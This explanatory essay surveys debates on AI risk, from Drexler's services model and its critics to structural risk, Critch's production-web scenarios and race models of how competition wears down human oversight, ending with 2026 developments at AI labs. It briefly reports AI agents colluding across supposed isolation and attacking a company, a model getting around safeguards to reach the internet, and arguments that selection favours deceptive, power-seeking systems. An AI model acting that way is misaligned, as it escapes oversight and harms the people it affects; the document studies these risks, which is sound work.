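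Ngo expected a combination of services to perform much worse than a unified agent. While writing his comments, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to divide that understanding between services. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

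Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a similar objection in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*. He noted that computer vision and language processing had both improved when researchers stopped designing the intermediate steps and trained one system from input to output. He expected services to arrive first because they need less computing power, but thought unified systems would later outperform them at most tasks. Drexler replied by email that the appeal of unified agents is an "illusion of simplicity", because a unified system still needs the separate parts even when they are hidden inside a closed box.

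Scott Alexander raised a different doubt in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report. People decide what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to try first, and he wondered whether systems that can't make these choices will fall behind those that can. He added that if a service finds plans only 10% better than people's while an open-ended agent would find far better ones, someone will eventually want the agent. He knew Drexler disagreed but couldn't see why.

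### Who controls the services

Even if Drexler's model succeeded completely, people would still have to govern very powerful tools. He has said he worries less about whether companies can build aligned AI than about whether the companies themselves are aligned with the general good.

Drexler's main answer to dangerous agents is that if services reach superhuman ability first, responsible people can use them to build defences that later agents can't break. Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's summary, asked why there would be time to do this, since anyone could assemble an agent from services, or use services to design one, as soon as the services were good enough. Shah suggested that Drexler thinks such an agent would be little stronger than the services around it. Dai replied that Drexler's report would then have no need to discuss special defences against agents. His best guess was that Drexler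 expected agents, unlike services, to require new conceptual breakthroughs.

Dai also doubted that the most useful protective services would come early. A service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be, for example, would have little past data to learn from, and any AI with enough general judgement to do the job would probably have created many risky technologies already. Shah admitted that he couldn't explain how to build such a service.

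Another forum reply described a scenario in which the United States discovers a much better chip for running AI and classifies it. Drexler hopes that several powers with similar services will deter each other from trying to dominate the world, but if one has a secret lead in hardware, the others may not be able to deter it. This could happen without any AI being misaligned, so more research on single-system alignment wouldn't remove the danger.

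Ngo drew the opposite lesson about research priorities, though he was less confident in it than in his other points. He thought systems of services were much less likely than unified agents to cause a catastrophe, and that a large risk is easier to reduce than a small one. For illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes four and a half. These numbers don't account for how many people already work on each problem. According to one forum count from that period, one person worked on services and tens or hundreds worked on agents. An additional researcher might therefore have achieved more by working on services, even if Ngo was right that agents were more dangerous.

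### The model in 2026

Drexler was largely right about how AI would speed up its own development. Companies are automating their research task by task. Anthropic says Claude now leads some of this work, which humans supervise. Claude helps build its successors but does not rewrite itself. Companies still do most of a model's training before they release it, as he described, and they sell agents as products for jobs such as writing and testing software.

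Drexler was wrong to expect that the services would be specialised. Alexander imagined one that could run a presidential campaign but would be useless for designing rockets. In 2026 one general model can attempt both. Drexler conceded in 2023 that he had pictured specialised systems, and that language models significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be harder to build. Ngo was right to expect unified systems. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, he contrasts this view with Drexler's reliance on separate modules to keep the whole system from becoming a dangerous agent.

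Drexler answers that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can fit a general model to a narrow role with instructions and some extra training. Much of the AI industry does work this way, running huge numbers of agents with limited jobs. But some of the safety in his original account came from real differences between the services. If ten thousand agents run on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them, and a critic may have the same blind spots as the system it is checking. Separation can also fail. METR, which tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had traded messages and attacked another company together. Developers may still be able to prevent collusion, as Drexler claims, but this case is a reason to doubt that they will manage it routinely.

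The limits on each job have loosened too. Agents now choose their own intermediate steps, search for information and work for hours on one assignment, which is close to the ability Alexander wondered about. Drexler expected pressure to do a task well to eliminate anything unrelated to it. One commenter under Shah's summary thought this underrated how easy it is to break out of a task, since designers don't know in advance which loopholes exist. The evidence of covert goals in language-model agents supports this objection. Drexler wrote in 2023 that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could also act out the worst kind of agent.

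Drexler's claim that general agents offer "no compelling value" has fared badly as a forecast of what companies would build. In 2023 he still saw no persuasive case for powerful unitary agents, but he expected people to develop them anyway. Whether they will outperform a well-run open agency is undecided, because a company that gives roles to many copies of one general model combines the two approaches. It is also too early to say whether people will keep making the strategic decisions, since that depends on what they do once AI advice is clearly better than their own judgement. The hope of having time to prepare looks weaker than it did in 2019, because limited services and general agents have improved together, often as the same model with different instructions, leaving little time to build the defences first.

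## Structural risk and processes that no single agent drives

One of Drexler's critics imagined a secret lead in AI chips. Such a lead would be dangerous even if every AI worked as its owners intended, because of what the technology does to relations between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual way of sorting AI risks has no good place for this kind of danger.

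### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, usually with malice, for example by faking a video of a politician or turning a drone into a bomb. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and therefore on remedies like punishing the culprit or improving the software. Structural risks arise earlier, when a technology changes the incentives and relations among actors in ways that can push even competent people with good intentions into dangerous choices.

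Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a series of mostly defensive decisions into a world war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but on this reading they contributed to the war without any malfunction or misuse.

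AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. A state with nuclear weapons deters attack because it could strike back. If AI helped a rival find its hidden submarines and missile launchers, the state might feel it had to escalate first in a crisis, even if its leaders only wanted to defend themselves. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

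Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

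Within a country, regulators and courts can change such incentives for every company at once, but no comparable authority governs countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An adversary could say the same about the United States. Zwetsloot and Dafoe still think cooperation is possible, because rivals who face a shared danger all gain by reducing it, and they point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

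### Whether structure is a separate kind of risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural causes to the steep slope before an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, takes up this comparison and concludes that structure is mainly a perspective that analysts can apply to any risk. If so, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of catastrophic AI risk is structural, but analysts can ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other interventions. This is a problem for critics who make claims about that proportion, because structural risk would not be a separate category to compare with takeover risk.

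The post does identify some cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as the nuclear example and AI that erodes privacy by making surveillance more profitable. It also puts Christiano's slow failure story in this group, but that classification is more doubtful. Christiano's systems pursue easily measured stand-ins for what people want, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call a system that behaves in unintended ways an accident risk.

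The Uber crash caused the most argument. The post had said it could partly be described as an accident, and a commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Another comment offered a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accidents. Rohin Shah, commenting under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

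That is a good reason to use the word carefully. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they could have left the brake on, and their chief executive could have told them that safety came first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a useful test, which asks whether the risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. The Uber crash mostly fails this test. The nuclear example comes much closer to passing, since a state that refused to use AI to track submarines wouldn't stop its rivals from doing it. So structure looks like a matter of degree, ranging from ordinary accidents in which incentives played some part to dangers that no single participant could remove.

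Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, did make a separate category, using a decision tree about who is accountable for the technology. The tree first asks whether one unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for creating it. If there is no such group, they classify the harm as diffusion of responsibility. If there is one, further questions divide the harm into five other types:

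- the technology had a bigger effect than its creators expected;
- it had a worse effect than they expected;
- they foresaw the harm and didn't care;
- criminals intended it;
- a state intended it.

Every harm fits somewhere in this tree, but Critch and Russell admit that this alone isn't very useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Their question about creators divides cases differently from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. A military that builds submarine-tracking AI is clearly accountable for it, so the nuclear example would not count as diffusion of responsibility, even though it is one of the best examples of a structural risk.

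### Processes that outlast their participants

Critch thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe had said too little about what keeps a harmful structure in place. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* he describes processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant, which has two properties:

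- **Robustness.** If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.
- **Agent-agnosticism.** Different people lead at different moments, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

Critch suspects that, for some processes that could lead to catastrophe, changing the conditions under which all AI systems and companies operate might be easier and more effective than changing one system or company. Similarly, someone who wants to keep a friend away from a restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend alone.

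Critch says a process this robust probably has a control loop behind it, a mechanism that corrects departures as a thermostat does. In an economy, competition can be that mechanism. Firms that produce faster grow and slower ones shrink, so production gets faster whoever runs the firms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm in ten hands all its decisions to AI and grows 30% a year, while the others keep people in charge and grow 5%. The automated firms will make up half the market after about ten years. If campaigners persuade half of the automated firms to put people back in charge at the start, reaching that share takes about three and a half years longer. If a new rule instead cuts the automated firms' growth to 10%, it takes about 47 years in total. The rule delays the process much more than persuasion does, but only removing the growth advantage entirely would stop it. The result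 depends on how large the advantage is and how long it lasts, and Critch estimates neither.

He doesn't think such processes are agents, or that they are all bad, and he would like to see more of them protecting people. He endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal to have private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI, so that regulation could keep up with the technology. He also admires organisations that run dangerous equipment for decades without disaster, because their routines keep working when individual staff make mistakes.

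### The production web and its variants

Critch's main example is a story about the economy. Software companies start selling "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. This production web soon needs nothing from outside. One of its companies builds a version of the software that can do engineering, including improving itself. Within a few years most of the human workers have left with generous pensions.

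People are happy for a while, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts can't help much, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims don't include human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

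Critch then changes who does what, but everyone dies in every version. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and a company later builds software to replace the managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments respond more firmly by demanding detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs too or lose importance. A much faster version replaces the companies with software organisations that make their own deals. They win people over with free houses and cover the Earth in factories a year or two after the first organisation appears.

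The versions show clearly what Critch means by a process that doesn't depend on particular agents. They are weaker evidence that such a process exists, because he wrote all the endings. They would be stronger evidence if some of them changed the conditions as well as the agents. For example, a large group of countries might keep strict rules and stay rich, or governments might keep the power to cut off the factories' electricity. In the version with adaptable banks, the outcome depends almost entirely on the assumption that strict countries can't hold out.

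Critch and Russell's retelling of the story has a less certain ending. People face a hard collective decision about when and how to physically stop the companies. At best they succeed but go through decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst there is a war, or people die before they can organise. Critch and Russell trace the outcome to four developments: AI spreads while it is helping its users; competition makes firms automate and prefer automated partners; people can't agree when to slow down; and the companies in the closed web have no economic reason to protect people. The failure to agree is the most open to change, and it is mostly political.

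They also offer real-world comparisons. People built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. The closest comparison is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and cut more than a trillion dollars from the value of the US stock market within minutes, with nobody in particular responsible. But people stepped in and reversed the damage, so the crash is an example of a harmful interaction that people could still stop.

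Critch applies the same idea to war. In his scenario, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises total retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers follow instructions to retaliate, based on false information from the system. Putting people in charge of the trigger doesn't help if they follow those instructions, because each country is still deterring threats with threats. It might help if an officer distrusted the alarm and refused, so it would matter a great deal who had the job. Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would make this "flash war" less likely. He thinks slower wars leave more time for somebody to make peace.

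### Two explanations of one disaster

Critch gives two explanations for the deaths in the production web. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents contributed and none was mainly responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure produced a process that gradually pushed people out of control and then out of existence. He compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. The first is a reason to give every system a strong preference against harming or sidelining people, while the second is a reason to reduce the pressure to produce and find ways for firms to cooperate more.

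Critch wants both, but he admits that nobody has worked out how much pressure an industry can tolerate, or what would convince firms that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one. Some alignment researchers doubt that companies whose AI faithfully served their shareholders would ever form a production web, in which case the first remedy might be enough. The number of systems that would need the right preferences also matters, since in the invented example above, a few firms that kept the old preferences would be enough to restart the process.

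### From one user and one system to many of each

Critch and Krueger (2020) made a more abstract version of the argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a year before Critch's stories. They avoid the idea of superintelligence and call AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop even if they all agreed to try. Such technology could be a collection of ordinary systems, including an economy of automated companies. They argue that people would probably not survive it without great care, because people need particular air, water, temperatures and food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. This explains why the production web ends in extinction and not just poverty.

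They describe people's relationship with AI as delegation, and divide it into four cases:

- **Single/single:** one person or organisation gives a task to one AI system.
- **Single/multi:** one person or organisation relies on several systems.
- **Multi/single:** several people or organisations share one system.
- **Multi/multi:** several people or organisations each depend on several systems, as when competing firms trade through their own programs.

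An organisation counts as a single party only if its members agree well enough to act as one. Critch and Krueger observe that most technical work on catastrophic risk has dealt with the single/single case, in which one party delegates to one AI system, and they think this case won't last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the owners may disagree about how to use it. The developer will want to sell copies, and other labs will try to build their own. They call this the multiplicity thesis. The quick turnover among leading labs in 2026 supports at least the claim that other labs will build their own systems.

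Critch and Krueger think it wise for researchers to prepare in advance for the multi/multi case, in which many people use many AI systems, but they don't say whether the optimistic or the pessimistic view of it is right. On the optimistic view, people with good single/single tools, which let one person direct one AI system, could cooperate by ordinary political means. The Montreal Protocol, for example, came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer. For the pessimistic view, they cite the flash crash and the First World War, in which generals used old tactics with new weapons.

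They are also fairly moderate about the transfer claim. They expect research on the single/single case to improve understanding of the other cases, and 12 of their 29 research directions concern the single/single case, compared with four for the multi/multi case. If the research does carry over, the remaining question is how much it leaves unsolved.

### What Critch thinks the field has missed

Later in 2020, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch scored whole areas of AI research on how much they help humanity survive and on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. By neglect he meant a lack of technical progress and not a lack of excitement. He called the scores "entirely subjective". These are four of them, out of ten:

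| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Training many agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch gives preference learning a low score because companies already have good commercial reasons to do it, and he thinks more reliable systems would mostly let them release products sooner. Although he criticises the single-agent picture, he gives training many agents together only 2 for helpfulness, since its most obvious use is deploying fleets of agents that could themselves be dangerous. The scores are easy to dispute, and one commenter who filled in the same table gave preference learning 8 for helpfulness.

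By 2021 Critch was describing the gap as too little overlap between people who think technically about AI catastrophe and people who think technically about group processes. The second group is large and growing, because many AI researchers study how alliances, language and the overuse of shared resources emerge when agents learn together. He thought most of the people applying such ideas to catastrophe came from the humanities and social sciences and weren't working on how to build the systems. Dafoe's paper on cooperative AI stood out to him because Dafoe wrote it with DeepMind researchers who had strong backgrounds in multi-agent learning. If Critch was right, the neglect claim was partly about two communities not talking to each other, which should be easier to fix than a shortage of experts.

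In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability and die out. He gives another 50% chance that they keep control at first but gradually hand the Earth over to AI, then die out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. Together, these make an 85% chance of extinction by about 2050. If humanity gets past the first danger, it still has about a 77% chance of dying from the second (50 out of the remaining 65). These are his personal estimates, and he doesn't derive them from a model.

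He had also changed his explanation. In the 2021 stories almost nobody wants the outcome. By 2024 he expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy without humans, and to gain power from it until AI replaced them too. He based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. This explanation depends partly on what people want, so better alignment wouldn't solve the problem if the AI faithfully served people who didn't mind humanity dying out.

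One reader replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. In this reader's view, the difficulty would be recognising the danger in time and agreeing what to do, and AI could help with both. That seems a strong objection to the claim, since the process is supposed to take more than a decade. Another reader thought any technology able to run an economy without people would probably kill them sooner in some other way. Critch agreed about the next ten years, but his estimate covers the period to 2050.

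Critch responded by helping to found a healthcare company, hoping that industries which exist to serve people will stay large enough to defend people politically. A reader asked how people could keep regulators on their side without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that they would need to hold on to some of that power to survive.

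## How competition wears down human oversight

Critch's stories assume that firms which keep people in charge can't withstand competition from firms that don't. The argument starts with the cost of supervision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's AI decides on a loan in seconds for about a cent, and an employee then spends ten minutes checking the decision, which costs 5 dollars. One decision in 500 is bad enough to lose the bank 1,000 dollars, and the check catches all of these. The check saves the bank 2 dollars per loan and costs 5, so the bank has a reason to drop it even without competitors. If each bad decision also costs other people 2,000 dollars, the check saves 6 dollars per loan in total, but the bank receives only 2 of them.

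Competition puts pressure on a bank that wants to keep human checks even though they cost more than they save. A rival that drops the checks saves 5 dollars per loan, loses 2 to bad decisions, and can charge 3 dollars less. The careful bank loses customers, so people check a smaller share of all loans even though that bank never changed its policy. Better AI adds to the pressure, because if one decision in 5,000 is bad, each check prevents only 20 cents in losses.

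*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes strong pressures to hand control to AI and reduce human oversight "in various settings". What might restrain these pressures differs across three of those settings. Firms that delegate decisions, like the bank or the companies in Critch's production web, have to worry about customers and courts. AI developers who cut safety work are less restrained, because a skipped test is hard to see from outside and most of the harm may fall on strangers. States that automate their defences are the least restrained. An officer who takes two minutes to confirm a target is a weakness if the enemy's weapons choose targets in seconds, and no court can make both sides keep a human in that role.

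### A game with two firms

In this game, which also uses invented numbers, two firms each decide whether to keep human review, and the entries are their profits.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 14 |
| **A drops review** | A 14, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

Firm A does better by dropping review whatever firm B does. If B keeps review, A earns 14 by dropping it instead of 10, and if B drops it, A earns 7 instead of 4. Dropping review is therefore A's dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both drop review and earn 7 each, although they would earn 10 each if both kept it. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

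Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 5 on any firm that drops review. A firm that drops it earns 9 instead of 10 if the other firm keeps it, and 2 instead of 4 if the other firm drops it. Each firm now earns more by keeping review whatever the other does, so both earn 10 and neither pays the fine. The fine has to be more than 4 for this to work. With a fine of 3.5, a firm would still drop review if its rival kept it (10.5 against 10) but not if its rival had dropped it (3.5 against 4), so one firm could end up keeping review while the other drops it.

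Each owner would earn more by dropping review even if both firms' AI systems were perfectly obedient. An obedient AI adviser, asked which choice pays better, would correctly recommend dropping it. The adviser could also help the firms write and monitor an agreement, but the agreement would work only by changing the payoffs, as the fine does.

Firms can sometimes keep human review without a regulator, but only if they compete year after year and can see what their rivals do. Suppose each of two firms keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A firm that cheats gains 4 units of profit in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. Cheating therefore leaves a firm worse off if it values next year's profit at more than four-sevenths of this year's.

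### Races with a finish line

Many people in AI think that the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system will win a prize so large that later years hardly matter. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of such a race in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each developer has a capability $c$, which is how quickly it could build the system if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which measures how likely it is to avoid disaster. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

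$$\text{score} = c - s$$

The developer with the highest score wins, and if there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, its rival's is 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and the loser gets nothing. The rival can score 0.6 by taking no precautions. To be sure of winning, the leader must keep its safety level just under 0.2, which leaves about an 80% chance of disaster. If the gap in capability is only 0.05, the chance of disaster is about 95%. In this model, the close competition that makes Hanson doubt a single takeover would make developers more careless.

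The result also depends on how much the loser minds losing. If the rival values the leader's safe success half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers the risk of disaster to 60%. The rival could overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, and would gain nothing by doing so, because a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's. A windfall clause, in which firms promise in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI, would help by making second place less bad.

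*To regulate or not* (2019) changes two of the assumptions. Its race takes many steps, and safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones. When the race is long, the prize for finishing first matters less relative to what developers earn along the way. The risk also falls only on the unsafe developer, which gives it a reason to be careful that it lacks when everyone shares the disaster.

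*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a shared disaster, however large, need not make developers careful. In its model, the advantage of being first removes the usual reason to delay a risky, irreversible investment, and developers race whatever the size of the catastrophe. As a simplified version, suppose a developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether it or its rival gets there first. Its expected loss is then the same either way, so only the prize affects its choice. But if it thinks holding back would cut the chance to 15%, a large enough catastrophe outweighs the prize. Racing whatever the size of the catastrophe therefore makes sense only for a developer who believes its own restraint would barely reduce the risk. The tenth-ranked firm can believe that more easily than one of the two or three leaders can.

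*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that states overestimate what they would gain by winning, that speed increases the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-firm game, this means the payoff of 14 for dropping review alone is too high. If that payoff were only 9, each firm would prefer to keep review as long as it expected the other to do the same, though both would still drop it if each expected the other to. The problem would then be mostly a lack of trust, and inspections and hotlines can build trust without any fine.

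### Selection without a decision

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the theory of evolution to AI. Selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions and build on those that succeed. Hendrycks expects companies to rely more and more on AI to stay competitive, and expects the most successful systems to be those that can deceive people and seek power. He compares them to a business that can steal trade secrets without getting caught, which has an edge over one that never commits fraud. His argument doesn't assume that the competition has an end point or that anyone decides to give up control.

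Competition can wear down human oversight even if the AI systems have no bad intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter AI that they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

An obvious objection to Hendrycks's comparison with evolution is that people do the selecting. Dog breeders also select, and they mostly get friendly dogs. Firms and customers can choose honest systems that are easy to correct, at least when they can tell which ones those are. Selection also needs variety, and only a few developers produce the most capable models, so there are fewer competing lines than the comparison suggests. But buyers can see a system's results much more easily than how it got them, which was Christiano's worry about training. Hendrycks's argument therefore seems much stronger for deception that nobody detects than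 for failures that lose customers.

### Liability and reputation

Hanson relies on law and customer choice to keep firms careful, and both can change the payoffs. A firm will keep review if dropping it would drive away enough customers to lower its payoff by more than 4. Customer pressure works well for payroll software, since staff notice at once when they aren't paid, but it works badly when customers can't see the difference or when the people at risk aren't customers.

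Liability deters a firm in the same way as the fine, provided the firm can pay. In the same invented units, a 1% chance of causing 500 in harm has an expected cost of 5, enough to deter the firm. But if the firm goes bankrupt after paying 100, its expected cost is only 1. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and says a firm's incentives under liability "do not line up".

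Amodei puts more faith in reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one firm spreads to others. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would give other firms a false idea of its importance. The effect is probably real, but only for practices that recruits know and care about.

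### What happened to review at one company

The best evidence on firms delegating work comes from software, where a colleague usually reviews a developer's proposed change to the code before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer within a year.

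Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Only part of this rise was due to AI, which the main estimate says increased a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of changes that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment.

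For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed roughly 89 of the 100 and 211 of the 310, so they were reviewing much more than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss security holes and problems that build up slowly. Still, the company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, in which case cutting back was sensible.

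The study is weaker evidence about competition. It covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and has no data on whether rivals gained or lost customers. The target came from management, and other studies suggest that review can shrink without much commercial rivalry. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

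*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results from the public code of 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The typical rate for AI-assisted changes was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate for "fleet operators", who run many agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. So a few very productive contributors may account for much of the decline. Code that is easy to produce can overwhelm reviewers even without competition, but competition helps explain why a firm would want so much of it so quickly.

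### Anthropic's promise to pause

Competition played a clearer part in Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a promise to pause training from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that this system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safeguards can't keep up.

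Anthropic's argument closely resembled the two-firm game. The company said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

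Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard and promised to match competitors' safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Mowshowitz raised the possibility that Anthropic was already judging each case on its merits, so the old promise had little effect.

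Anthropic therefore gave up a promise about the future, but there is no sign that it stopped any existing safety work. This is better evidence that competition makes firms unwilling to bind themselves alone than that it makes them cut the safety work they already do. The earlier policy also had some of the effect Amodei hoped for, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

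### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, leading developers did slow down. A public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urged people to prepare for a possible slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how many became more alarmed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers had to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

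OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic slowed down alone even though Semafor had reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted any company could do so without regulation.

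These events refute the strongest version of the claim, in which no developer will accept a disadvantage unless its rivals do. They fit a weaker version quite well. OpenAI stopped after failures in its own systems, so it had its own reasons to be careful. Anthropic was among the leaders, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which Amodei announced eleven days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public.

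The effect of competition is still clearest in the waiting periods. Amodei wants a law that would stop developers from using a much more capable model to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, which partly explains the shorter wait, but the gap is also what one would expect from a firm willing to do more if its rivals had to do the same. He says only a law can ensure that everyone complies. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, so competition between states limits what he will accept even from a law.

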